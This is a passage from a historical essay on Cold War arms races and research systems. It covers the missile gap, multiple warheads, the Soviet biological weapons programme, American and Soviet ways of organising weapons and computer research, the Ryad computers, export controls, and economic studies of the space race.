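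Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact. American analysts later concluded that the Soviet leadership had already decided, in about 1958, to deploy only a few of its first, very cumbersome ICBMs and to concentrate on a smaller successor. Claiming a lead won Khrushchev some prestige but also gave the United States a reason to build more missiles.

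The error became clear in 1961. The first fully successful mission of Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite, had returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union in August 1960 than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the Office of the Historian prints in the State Department's documentary series.

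Belfield and Ruhl quote a more famous figure from Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst and nuclear adviser, who recalled that the 1961 estimate credited the Soviet Union with "exactly four ICBMs" at Plesetsk, in the north, when the United States had about forty. The September estimate does not give that figure for the Soviet force. A fuller text, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), gives only a guess for Plesetsk, which might have as few as two launchers but possibly four or more. According to the CIA's review, even the range of 10 to 25 was somewhat high, and the agencies later lowered it. Four may therefore be closer to the truth, but it is not what officials read in September 1961. The United States was ahead in either case, since its forty or so missiles outnumbered even the top of the range.

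By then the United States had already started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes in response to the Soviet successes of 1957. Officials used the corrected estimate to reconsider weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963, but they did not cut the force to match. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, argued that the planned number of missiles rested on an exaggerated estimate. At a meeting that November officials still settled on 1,200 ICBMs, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare.

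Eisenhower doubted the missile gap from the start. When the charges began to spread in 1958, he asked his staff secretary what had happened to the missing Soviet bombers, and learned that the old estimates had assumed a bomber factory that nobody had seen. He also had the U-2 photographs, but they never settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed, and he stopped the flights for sixteen months in the middle of the controversy. He therefore relied heavily on judgement. He could not share his evidence without revealing the U-2, so his critics argued from the more alarming figures that reached them. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles and thought they were being cautious, unaware that some agencies expected 50.

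### Multiple warheads and missile defence

The next worry was that Soviet missile defences might stop an American attack and so weaken deterrence. One answer was to put several warheads on each missile, with each warhead sent to its own target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRV). A defence with 100 interceptors that each destroyed one warhead could stop 100 single-warhead missiles. If each of those missiles carried three warheads, 200 warheads would get through.

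American intelligence on Soviet missile defences changed repeatedly. In March 1961 a Soviet interceptor destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead in a test. At about the same time, the Soviet Union began building what looked like a defensive system around Leningrad, but abandoned it within a few years. American satellites then found another set of sites, which analysts called the Tallinn line, and the Soviet Union began building a system to protect Moscow. Some analysts feared that the Tallinn line was the start of a nationwide missile defence. In November 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, announced that the Soviet Union was deploying missile defences and that he wanted to go ahead with Poseidon, a submarine missile designed to carry many warheads.

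The American fear that the Soviet Union was building a nationwide missile defence was mistaken. The Tallinn line was meant to shoot down aircraft, as most American analysts had concluded by late 1967. The Moscow system was a real missile defence, but it was small and was being built slowly. Between 1961 and 1967 the American multiple-warhead programme had sped up and slowed down with the intelligence on Soviet defences, but it did not slow after the reassuring findings of 1967. The United States flight-tested the new missiles in August 1968 and began to deploy them in 1970.

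### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about the United States, and persisted in it for much longer. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Both countries signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid much of a growing weapons programme. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

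Many people in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that they were keeping up with a secret American one. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited the former American weapons sites with a Soviet inspection team and found them derelict or in use for other work. By then Biopreparat had been operating under this false belief for almost two decades.

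The United States may have encouraged that belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, reported in 2000 that American counter-intelligence had fed Moscow false information about a continuing secret programme. It is unclear how much the Soviet leadership relied on this information. Soviet scientists also had their own reasons to want the work. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, pressed the military case for modern molecular biology, a field in which the country was far behind and short of money.

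This evidence is weaker than the evidence on American missiles. Most of the relevant Soviet archives are closed, and a memoirist who had spent years making illegal weapons had an obvious motive to say he believed the other side was doing the same. One of the few internal papers to emerge is a 1990 memorandum about the programme from the Politburo member Lev Zaikov to Mikhail Gorbachev. It shows that the top leadership knew of the work by then, but not what Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues thought about the United States when they expanded it in the early 1970s.

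### Reaction or momentum

These records are relevant to the dispute over action and reaction, meaning whether states develop new weapons in response to their rivals. The main alternative explanation is that military services, contractors and scientists at home push for new weapons for their own reasons.

The missile estimates are good evidence that domestic interests influenced how agencies judged the Soviet threat. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list each agency's 1960 forecasts for mid-1963, all made from the same data. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, expected 700 Soviet ICBMs. The CIA expected 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 200. Kaplan found a similar pattern in the Air Force's response to the danger. It accepted plans to disperse its bombers and keep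 some in the air, which justified buying more of them, but it resisted underground shelters that would have protected the ones it had.

Self-interest explains why the agencies disagreed, but not why all of them guessed too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, and its forecast for mid-1961 was closer to the Air Force's than to the Army and Navy's. Even the low forecast of 50 was at least twice the number the agencies accepted in September 1961. The CIA's review attributed the high forecasts to a shortage of evidence, Khrushchev's threats and the speed with which the Soviet Union had built shorter-range missiles. The agencies were therefore reacting to their rival, but to a mistaken picture of it. In its 1961 dissent, the Air Force even argued that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy was a sign of a substantial missile force, which is what Khrushchev would have wanted it to conclude.

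The multiple-warhead case is harder to settle. Koubi, whose model predicts that a state will work harder when it fears falling behind, interpreted the changes of pace as responses to the other side's actions. So did the political scientist Ted Greenwood, whose *Making the MIRV* (1975) is the standard history, although he also gave weight to technical opportunity and bargaining inside the Pentagon. Others saw momentum as the main cause. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed research at the Pentagon, pointed out that much of the technology came from space rockets that could release several satellites into different orbits. On this view, once engineers knew how to build multiple-warhead missiles, the armed services and contractors would want them whatever the Soviet Union did.

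The programme did not slow down in 1967 even though the threat had shrunk, which counts against a simple action-and-reaction account. Defenders of that account can reply that a new missile takes years to develop, and that the Soviet Union might have upgraded its anti-aircraft sites faster than the United States could restart a cancelled programme. This is a reasonable argument for caution. But if news of a growing threat speeds up a programme, while news of a shrinking threat can be dismissed as temporary, the account explains how a race accelerates and does little to explain how it ends.

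Momentum explains 1967 well, but the years before it less well. The same services and contractors wanted the programme throughout, which cannot explain why it slowed down when the news about Soviet defences improved. By 1967 the programme was close to flight testing and had acquired other uses. Multiple warheads let each missile cover more targets, which suited the Air Force and also helped McNamara refuse requests for more missiles. Most likely, Soviet defences determined how fast the programme moved in its early years, and by 1967 it had enough supporters to continue without that justification. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 provides another test. It limited each side to 200 interceptors, which removed most of the original reason for multiple warheads, but the United States went on deploying them.

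Gray doubted that Soviet programmes answered particular American ones, and he thought both camps paid too little attention to how different the two countries were. He attributed Soviet weapons to inertia, bureaucratic politics and lasting military aims. He also argued that the ABM treaty suited Moscow because it closed off a competition in missile defence in which the Soviet Union was almost a decade behind. But this was a diplomatic reaction to a specific American programme, the Safeguard missile defence. Models of military races mostly let the side that is behind choose only how hard to work, so they leave out what the Soviet Union did here, which was to persuade the United States to end the competition.

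### Sprinting against nobody

Belfield and Ruhl treat the German bomb and the missile gap as warnings. In both cases, they argue, leading American experts believed they were in a desperate race and sprinted when they did not need to, and several later called it the greatest mistake of their lives. The sprints also produced dangerous weapons sooner. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, and Soviet spies could not have stolen its secrets if it had not existed. ICBMs left a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

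Defenders of Roosevelt's 1942 decision usually say it was right given the information available, and Belfield and Ruhl agree. A German monopoly of the bomb would have been a catastrophe, and nobody in Washington could rule it out. They suggest that better intelligence in 1942 might have reduced the need for the project. This is doubtful, because Germany made its own decision in the same month as Roosevelt. Even an excellent spy could hardly have reported it in time, and Hitler could have changed his mind. Their criticism applies much better to late 1944, when the Americans had the captured papers and continued the project.

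During the missile gap scare, the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than Americans feared, but it was trying to build them. It tested an ICBM before the United States had a working one, and in 1961 it was urgently developing a replacement. American analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers within a few years. The American effort had also begun before the scare. Spending on missiles rose from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*. The false alarm can therefore explain why the United States built faster, and perhaps why it built so many, but not why it built ICBMs at all. The Soviet biological programme is a better example than the missile gap of a state racing a rival that wasn't competing, since the United States had stopped its own programme.

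Another problem with arguing from cases like these is that people study famous mistakes much more than correct warnings. The missile gap has a large literature because it was wrong and because it figured in the 1960 presidential election. The September 1961 estimate that ended it also confirmed another alarm, about the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. The agencies had already estimated that the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, which had ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles. Using new evidence, analysts firmly identified about 50 sites with roughly 200 launch pads between the Baltic and southern Ukraine, and they kept their total almost unchanged. Their earlier estimate of the scale of the threat had been right, although they had mistakenly thought the missiles were mobile.

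American suspicions about Soviet biological weapons also proved correct. In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the scale of the programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

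Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Kaplan describes a head of naval intelligence who refused for many years to believe that the test had happened. He had worked on the American bomb during the war and could not accept that another country, least of all the Soviet Union, could do the same.

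## How the United States and the Soviet Union organised research

Fear of a rival could persuade a government to spend more, but someone had to decide what to build and make it work. The United States and the Soviet Union organised this work very differently, and historians often use the difference to explain why both could build missiles but only the United States built a strong computer industry. Institutional histories are good for tracing how a proposal became a product, but they rely heavily on memoirs by people who are often defending what they did.

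The table shows the usual pattern for a military project. There were many exceptions, some of them important.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Scientists, firms or officers | Political leaders and ministries, although leading designers also lobbied them |
| Who paid | The armed services and several agencies, each with its own budget | The state, through a central plan |
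| Who did the work | Firms, universities and government laboratories, often under contract | Institutes and design bureaus belonging to the Academy of Sciences or a ministry |
| Who could learn of the result | Anyone, unless it was secret | Often only the institute and its customer |
| How it reached civilian industry | The contractor looked for other customers | A ministry had to plan civilian production |

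### Many American sponsors

The engineer Vannevar Bush ran the American government's research office during the Second World War. In July 1945 he proposed a permanent successor in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), which argued that new weapons, medicines and industries all depended on basic research, and that the government should pay universities to do more of it. Between 1930 and 1940 government and industry had raised their research spending from $140 million to $309 million, while colleges and universities had raised theirs only from $20 million to $31 million. Bush wanted a single agency with stable funds that would leave the choice of methods and staff to the universities.

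He also wanted this agency to work on weapons. It would stay in close touch with the Army and Navy, but Congress would fund it directly, and it could start military research without the services' permission. He proposed that a board of officers and civilians release most of the wartime findings so that firms and teachers could use them.

Congress took five years to create the National Science Foundation (NSF), while its members disagreed about who should control it, who should own the patents and how to divide grants between regions. Meanwhile, the Navy's research office, the National Institutes of Health and the Atomic Energy Commission expanded their own programmes, as France Córdova, a later NSF director, explains in a foreword to Bush's report. The United States therefore ended up with several sponsors of basic research, which Bush had not planned. One advantage was that scientists could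 take a rejected idea to another agency.

The new National Science Foundation (NSF) had only $3.5 million in 1952, while the Department of Defense spent about $1 billion on research, 90 per cent of the federal total, according to CSIS's *Tech-Politik* (2019), a policy brief by Seth Center and Emma Bates. Some members of Congress suspected the NSF of planning a federal takeover of education. They became more generous after it published a detailed study in 1955 of how many scientists and engineers the Soviet Union was training, and Congress gave it $40 million. Competition with the Soviet Union was therefore already increasing funding for civilian science before Sputnik.

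In 1958, the year after Sputnik, the US government created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) for civilian space flight and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, for advanced military research. That year's National Defense Education Act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science and languages. Most of these ideas were older than Sputnik, but the launch won them the votes and money they needed. Officials had already drafted much of the education law, and CSIS describes NASA as existing by then in almost all but name.

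Federal research spending peaked at 1.86 per cent of GDP in 1964, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). That was 67 per cent of all American research and development, and business paid for most of the rest. By 2024 federal spending had fallen to 0.63 per cent of GDP, less than a fifth of the national total, while business spending had risen to 2.54 per cent. The federal figures include health and other civilian research as well as defence.

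Much of the money went to outside organisations under contract. Stanford University's provost, Fred Terman, built up science and engineering there partly to win such contracts, and he persuaded young electronics firms to move nearby. From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, the aerospace company Lockheed was the largest employer in what became Silicon Valley. California refused to enforce agreements that stopped employees from joining a competitor, so engineers could take what they had learned to another firm or start their own.

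### Who bought the first chips

The integrated circuit, or chip, puts several electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor. Engineers at two American companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented it in 1958 and 1959. Neither company was filling a military order for one, but the armed forces soon became interested. EEJournal describes an early Navy order for 64 simple circuits at $1,000 each, which Texas Instruments built by hand and did not deliver until late 1962.

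Two much larger customers appeared that year. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chose Fairchild's chips for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force chose integrated circuits for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile. Both systems needed light, very reliable electronics. FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018) quotes the historian Leslie Berlin as saying that the Pentagon would pay "almost anything" for such a circuit.

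At first the government bought the entire output. The figures behind this table come from a study by the economist Richard Nelson and are given on the website History of Computer Communications.

| Year | Sales to the federal government ($ million) | Sales to everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
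| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Other buyers overtook the government in 1967, although federal purchases were still growing. Between 1965 and 1968, the government doubled its spending, while sales to other buyers rose about ninefold, from $22 million to $197 million.

Popular accounts probably give Apollo too much credit for early demand for chips. The Computer History Museum's *1962* says that the Apollo computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. The federal government spent about $54 million on chips from 1962 to 1964. A NASA web page claims that MIT had used some 60 per cent of the world's available chips by 1963, which could be true only of the earliest output. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single customer, according to the Computer History Museum. Apollo was important mainly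 because it was early and demanding, and because NASA's choice of the new circuits gave other buyers a reason to trust them.

A chip industry might have developed without the government's orders. A hearing-aid amplifier with a chip in it went on sale in 1964, and the two firms that invented the chip would have looked for commercial customers anyway. The orders probably brought cheap chips to civilian buyers some years sooner, because the government paid high prices while the manufacturers were still learning to make chips. The firms could then use the same factories and staff to supply everyone else.

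### Soviet institutes and closed towns

In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party leadership and the Council of Ministers approved major projects by decree. From 1957, a Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the ministries that developed and built weapons. The Academy of Sciences did most of the basic research, universities mainly taught, and institutes under the ministries worked on military and industrial applications.

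The Soviet Union separated research from teaching partly for political reasons. Many of its best scientists had trained before the revolution, and CSIS explains that the government wanted their skills but did not want them to influence students. It therefore put them in the Academy and gave them privileges. As a result, Soviet students had less chance than students at Stanford to learn from people doing new research.

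Central control also had advantages. A scientist who convinced a central committee or a powerful patron could spend years on an unpopular subject. The state could move experts across the country, take money from consumers to pay for a bomb or a rocket and, in Stalin's time, use forced labour. By 1991 the Soviet Union had the largest scientific community in the world and perhaps half of the world's engineers. But if the leadership made a mistake, scientists had no other source of support. When the government banned genetics research in 1948, Soviet geneticists had no second agency or private foundation that could keep them at work.

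The Soviet state built or expanded towns for its most important military research. Economists writing for the research network CEPR count 95 of these science cities in what is now Russia, most of them specialising in military-related fields such as nuclear physics, aerospace and chemistry. Planners chose places that were easy to guard or control, regardless of economic considerations. Some were closed cities, left off public maps and open to outsiders only with a permit.

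Soviet institutes kept secrets from one another. In his 1988 article *How technology fuels the arms race*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista blamed this secrecy and the rigid hierarchy for holding back Soviet innovation. American weapons laboratories kept secrets too, but many of the firms and universities that did secret work also did open work, where they could use the skills they had acquired.

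The military share of Soviet research was clearly large, but nobody outside the government knew what it was. The published defence budget was a single figure that left out most weapons research, and converting roubles into dollars added a large error. If Acland-Hood's assumption about the Soviet share of world military research was right, the Soviet Union spent $20 billion to $24 billion on military research in 1983. Calculating what share of Soviet science this represented would also require a reliable total for civilian research. Many institutes did both kinds of work, so a precise percentage would be misleading.

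### A Soviet version of IBM's computers

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had many computer models, and a program written for one seldom ran on another. V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, later a chief designer, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that twenty-six institutes and design bureaus were developing machines and parts, and that more than thirty plants helped make them. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, warned that the country trailed the United States by a factor of 22 in the number of computers it produced and 65 in their power.

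In 1964 the American company IBM announced System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet radio industry ministry wanted a similar family, which it called Ryad, meaning "row" or "series". In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended that the new machines use the architecture of System/360, the instructions and data formats that programs depend on. Soviet engineers would still design their own circuits, but the machines could run IBM's software.

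The exact date of the decision is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, noted that the official history gave December 1969, although a senior Academy official had leaked the decision about five years earlier. Most likely, people in different offices favoured the idea at different times, and the leadership ended the argument only in 1969.

Software was the best reason to follow IBM. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, defended the decision in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He recalled that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write comparable system software. In 1969 Dorodnitsyn told officials that the Soviet stock of programs was about where the American stock had been in 1960. Tests found that IBM's programs took up only a third to two-thirds of the memory that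 similar programs needed on two leading Soviet machines. Firms in Britain and West Germany had adopted much the same architecture, and Levin took this as a sign that it would suit most users. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) concluded that following a proven design had spared the Soviet Union and its allies many of the risks of developing a new series.

Critics at the time doubted that compatibility mattered so much. Sergei Lebedev, the Soviet Union's most distinguished computer designer, expected large and small machines to do such different work that users would rarely need to move a program between them. Later critics argue more convincingly that a country that follows another's design will always be behind it. CSIS blames the Soviet leadership for giving up broad research to copy instead, wrongly assuming that computers would improve at the steady pace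 of earlier technologies. Bodrova and Kalinov argue in *How IBM Won* (2025) that ministries put their own interests first and that the government ignored alternatives proposed by leading scientists.

In a decree of 30 December 1967, the Soviet government planned both to make its own computers and to acquire foreign technology. Many histories treat the decree as the moment when the Soviet Union abandoned its own computers. Cappiello uses the historian Anne Fitzpatrick's name for it, the "Make-or-Take" decision. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025), in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, read the text after it became available to researchers in 2025. The government planned to increase production of existing Soviet models, build 40 new plants and institutes, rebuild 56 others and produce 24,300 computers by 1975. Negotiators would also seek licences for the best foreign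 equipment, but the foreign currency set aside for samples was only 3 to 4 million roubles over three years.

By June 1969, according to a senior party official, funding was 2.8 times lower than the leadership had promised. Builders had completed 90,000 square metres of floor space in 1968 instead of 126,000, and the new Moscow institute in charge of Ryad was short of equipment and mathematicians. Bodrova and colleagues think that copying IBM led to the gradual decline of Soviet designs, but their evidence suggests that a purely Soviet programme would also have been short of money.

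In 1969 Bashir Rameev, the deputy chief designer, proposed switching to the British company ICL's version of the architecture, because ICL's machines were easier to obtain and the company was willing to help. The supporters of IBM replied that they had already done a lot of work and that IBM had better software and more complete manuals. They won that December, and Rameev left the project. The historian Boris Malinovsky, relying on Rameev's memories, presents this as a dramatic turning point. Levin's essay treats it as less important, on the grounds that the two designs were very similar, but Levin had sided with the IBM supporters.

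The Soviet bloc's Ryad computer programme had poor results. Officials had hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryad computers would be available between 1971 and 1975. In *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies had made about 1,700, mostly small models. Soviet output grew quickly, from 10 machines in 1971 to 700 in 1975, but users complained about overheating and unreliable disc drives. The CIA put Soviet computing about ten years behind the West overall. In a 1980 study, it estimated that the gap for general-purpose computers had been about seven years in the mid-1970s. It expected the gap to grow, and the Soviet bloc to be using machines in the late 1980s that were comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

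Copying was probably not the main cause, because East Germany copied IBM more closely than the Soviet Union did and got better results. Its engineers took apart and measured IBM equipment, and by the CIA's estimate they spent at least 7,000 working years on their Ryad model. It ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and an American manufacturer that examined it reportedly found it very reliable. By contrast, an attempt in Hungary to run an IBM program on a small Soviet model failed. East Germany also used Western components, while Soviet factories struggled to make enough good chips. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum makes a similar argument about an improved Polish model, which had better components and was more than twice as fast as a Soviet model completed a year later. The decision to copy may still have been wrong in the long run, but a factory that could not supply good chips for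 an IBM design would have had the same trouble with a Soviet one.

### What export controls did

The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which began work around 1950. The controls stopped the Soviet Union from buying large numbers of IBM computers, or a complete chip industry with training and spare parts. Levin's institute got its first IBM System/360, a second-hand one, in 1971. A year earlier, Soviet programmers had been travelling to East Germany to use one.

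The controls did not keep out ideas or machines. Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM programming manuals, and the CIA judged in 1980 that IBM's technical information, both public and confidential, had helped the Ryad engineers more than the machines had. The Soviet Union secretly acquired several System/360 computers in the second half of the 1960s and later bought equipment for making chips, circuit boards and memory, some of it illegally. Presses and test machines it acquired illegally allowed it to fit more memory in models developed after 1974. Some trade was open, such as a French company's licence for Hungary's smallest Ryad model.

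Chip manufacturing was harder to copy than computer architecture. An engineer could learn an instruction set from a manual, but a high yield of good chips required precise machinery, pure materials and experienced staff. A smuggled machine also came without the supplier's engineers to install and maintain it. Export controls therefore did most damage in manufacturing, where the Soviet Union was already weakest. They probably slowed Soviet computing and made it more expensive, although nobody can say by how many years. The Soviet Union might have been able to buy some of the technology it lacked, but its government failed to find the foreign currency for British and West German licences when its negotiators were discussing them.

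Levin believed that IBM did not object to Soviet copies of its architecture, because the copies weakened its British and West German competitors in a market that the American embargo closed to IBM.

### Why rockets did not lead to computers

The Soviet Union succeeded with rockets and nuclear weapons, so a general inability to do advanced engineering does not explain its trouble with computers. A bomb or a rocket had one customer, who knew what it should do and would pay almost any price. A few hundred units were enough to make a military difference. The state could put its best people in one place, and a successful test showed that they had finished.

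A computer industry needs thousands of identical machines that ordinary staff can operate and repair. It also needs programs for payrolls, factories, railways and many other uses that no central designer fully understands. Levin recalled that in the mid-1960s few potential Soviet users could name a specific problem for which they urgently needed a computer. In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, he conceded that the people who designed, built and used the machines were too separate from one another. Significant numbers of display terminals for shared computers appeared only around 1985 to 1987, when personal computers were already replacing such systems.

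Military priority helped Soviet rocketry but hurt civilian computing, because civilian users were left with the rejected chips. The CIA reported that the Soviet armed forces had first choice of the better chips while output was small. In the United States, military orders created a commercial market by leading firms to expand production and sell the surplus elsewhere, but a Soviet chip factory had neither the freedom nor much reason to look for new customers.

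The military also supervised the design of Ryad. Przhijalkovskiy thought this made the computers more reliable, but also heavier, slower to develop and notably more expensive. The defence ministry bought no more than a fifth of them, and the rest went to civilian customers, who paid for features they did not need. Levin thought experience had proved military standards right for both kinds of user. Przhijalkovskiy's view is more convincing, at least on the cost, because the CIA heard so many complaints from users about breakdowns.

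The Soviet Union also concentrated its research because its economy was much smaller than the American one, and its leaders could not afford several competing approaches in every field. This limit makes a concentrated programme for rockets and bombs look sensible. It also meant that the country had no alternative if it chose the wrong approach to computers or underfunded the right one.

### Evangelista's two patterns

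In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Evangelista turned contrasts like these into a general account of how the two countries developed weapons. He found that American innovations came "from the bottom", from military officials and researchers in companies and government, whereas Soviet innovations came "from the top", usually because the leadership wanted to respond to something abroad. Soviet researchers had ideas too, but secrecy and hierarchy made it hard for them to find allies. Once the leaders had decided to act, they could concentrate resources and mass-produce the weapon.

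Evangelista's main example is tactical nuclear weapons, which were meant for the battlefield. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the American general James Gavin argued for them in print in 1950 and 1951, and scientists in a study called Project Vista looked into their use in Europe. The weapons became part of national policy only in October 1953. Evangelista (1989), in *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited*, also traced the idea for the Strategic Defense Initiative to physicists and weapons designers, especially at the Livermore laboratory in California, although most people remember it as President Reagan's personal project. By March 1982, a year before Reagan's speech announcing the initiative, funding for missile defence had already risen by 57 per cent in a year.

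Bush had made a similar argument decades earlier, in a 1949 book that Classics of Strategy and Diplomacy discusses. He maintained that democracies innovate better because people with new ideas can bypass an unhelpful superior. When the American army showed little interest in an amphibious tank during the war, civilian scientists arranged for President Roosevelt to see pictures of it. Bush contrasted this with Germany, which sent young radar scientists to the front and never produced a working proximity fuse, a radio device that explodes a shell near its target. But Germany also built the V-2 rocket, and Bush admitted in 1945 that the Allies could stop it only by capturing the launch sites.

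Sputnik is a difficult case for Evangelista's account. The idea came from below, from the rocket designer Sergei Korolev, who proposed a satellite to the government in 1954. The leadership approved one in January 1956, six months after the United States had announced its own plans, and the American announcement helped Korolev get that approval. When the first design fell behind schedule, he won permission to launch a simpler satellite before the Americans could launch theirs. This fits the second half of Evangelista's finding better than the first.

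The rocket that carried Sputnik, an intercontinental missile, fits the theory less well because it was not a copy of an American weapon. Both governments gave their intercontinental missiles high priority in 1954, and the Soviet one flew successfully first. One could still call it a response, since Soviet leaders wanted it partly because the United States had bombers and overseas bases within reach of Soviet territory. But by that standard almost any Soviet weapon could count as a response to something American, and it would be hard to imagine evidence against the theory.

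Evangelista's claim has exceptions on both sides. In the Soviet Union, the biochemist Ovchinnikov lobbied from below for biological weapons research. In the United States, the 1961 commitment to a Moon landing came from President Kennedy. Ryad is closer to the pattern, because a ministry launched it in response to an American product, but the ministry had to bargain with institutes that preferred their own machines. The claim best describes what usually happened, and it is more useful for explaining who had to be convinced than for predicting which country would be first.

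Others explained Soviet weapons decisions differently. His 1984 article, *Why the Soviets Buy the Weapons They Do*, reviewed three books that disagreed about the causes. Two of the authors stressed Western threats, another stressed bureaucratic politics, and David Holloway gave weight to both.

### Two countries with many differences

Evangelista's 1989 article used the comparison to test a theory that policy depends more on the issue than on the country. The theory implies that the two superpowers should have developed weapons in much the same way, but they did not. This is good evidence that the country mattered, but it cannot show which feature of the country did. The United States was richer, had suffered far less in the war, held competitive elections, had private firms and could trade with most of the advanced economies. With only two cases, any of these differences, or several together,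 might explain the result.

The American and Soviet cases also influenced each other. Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, makes this point when discussing a book by Dima Adamsky on modern precision weapons and the changes in warfare that came with them. The United States developed most of the technology, but Soviet thinkers were the first to work out a theory of what it meant. Soviet designers who knew that an American project had succeeded could also skip approaches that American engineers had already ruled out. This made central direction look more efficient than it would have been for a country exploring alone.

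Comparisons within the Soviet bloc remove some of these problems. Soviet rockets succeeded and Soviet computers failed under the same political system, so central control alone cannot explain the failure. The Soviet Union and East Germany both had planned economies and both followed IBM, but East Germany made the better machine. Britain and West Germany had private firms, open universities and access to American components, but their computer makers also borrowed an American architecture and, by Levin's account, steadily fell behind IBM.

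## Statistical studies of what the Cold War races produced

The history of the chip industry shows that military money helped to create civilian products, but it does not measure how much the economy gained. Economists estimate that gain by comparing places, industries or years that received much public research money with others that received little. The comparison is difficult because governments choose whom to pay. NASA, for example, hired firms that were already good at what it needed, and those firms might have grown without its contracts.

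A firm can also grow without becoming more productive. If it doubles its staff, machinery and output, its value added (sales minus the cost of materials and parts) doubles too, but each worker and machine produces no more than before. Economists detect productivity gains with total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. They usually look for spillovers in this measure, because a firm that gets an idea free from someone else's research should be able to produce more with the same resources.

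### The Moon race and American factories

NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it was 4.4 per cent of all federal spending. Its contractors employed 30,500 people on NASA work in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied how this spending affected American manufacturing.

Kantor and Whalley first had to find out which American firms were suited to space work before the space race began. They could not use NASA's own choices, because the agency looked for technologies in which American firms already led, and such firms may have been about to grow anyway. Instead, they took technical terms from the CIA's declassified estimates of Soviet space technology and searched for them in American patents from before 1958. Soviet engineers chose technologies that suited the mission and their own strengths, so their choices did not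 depend on which American counties were about to prosper.

The unit of comparison is a county-industry, such as electronics in Los Angeles County. The 2023 version covers 86 urban counties and 19 industries between 1947 and 1992. As an invented example, suppose value added in electronics rose by 60 per cent in counties where firms had space-related patents before Sputnik and by 25 per cent elsewhere. Part of that 35-point gap might exist only because inventive places grow faster. If the gap between the same two groups of counties was 5 points in an industry that NASA hardly used, the estimated effect of the space race would be the remaining 30 points.

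In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that employment, value added and capital grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to counties and industries that had lacked the technology. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The firms that benefited became bigger but not noticeably more productive. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s and 1970s, although they should grow over time when a new technology takes years to learn.

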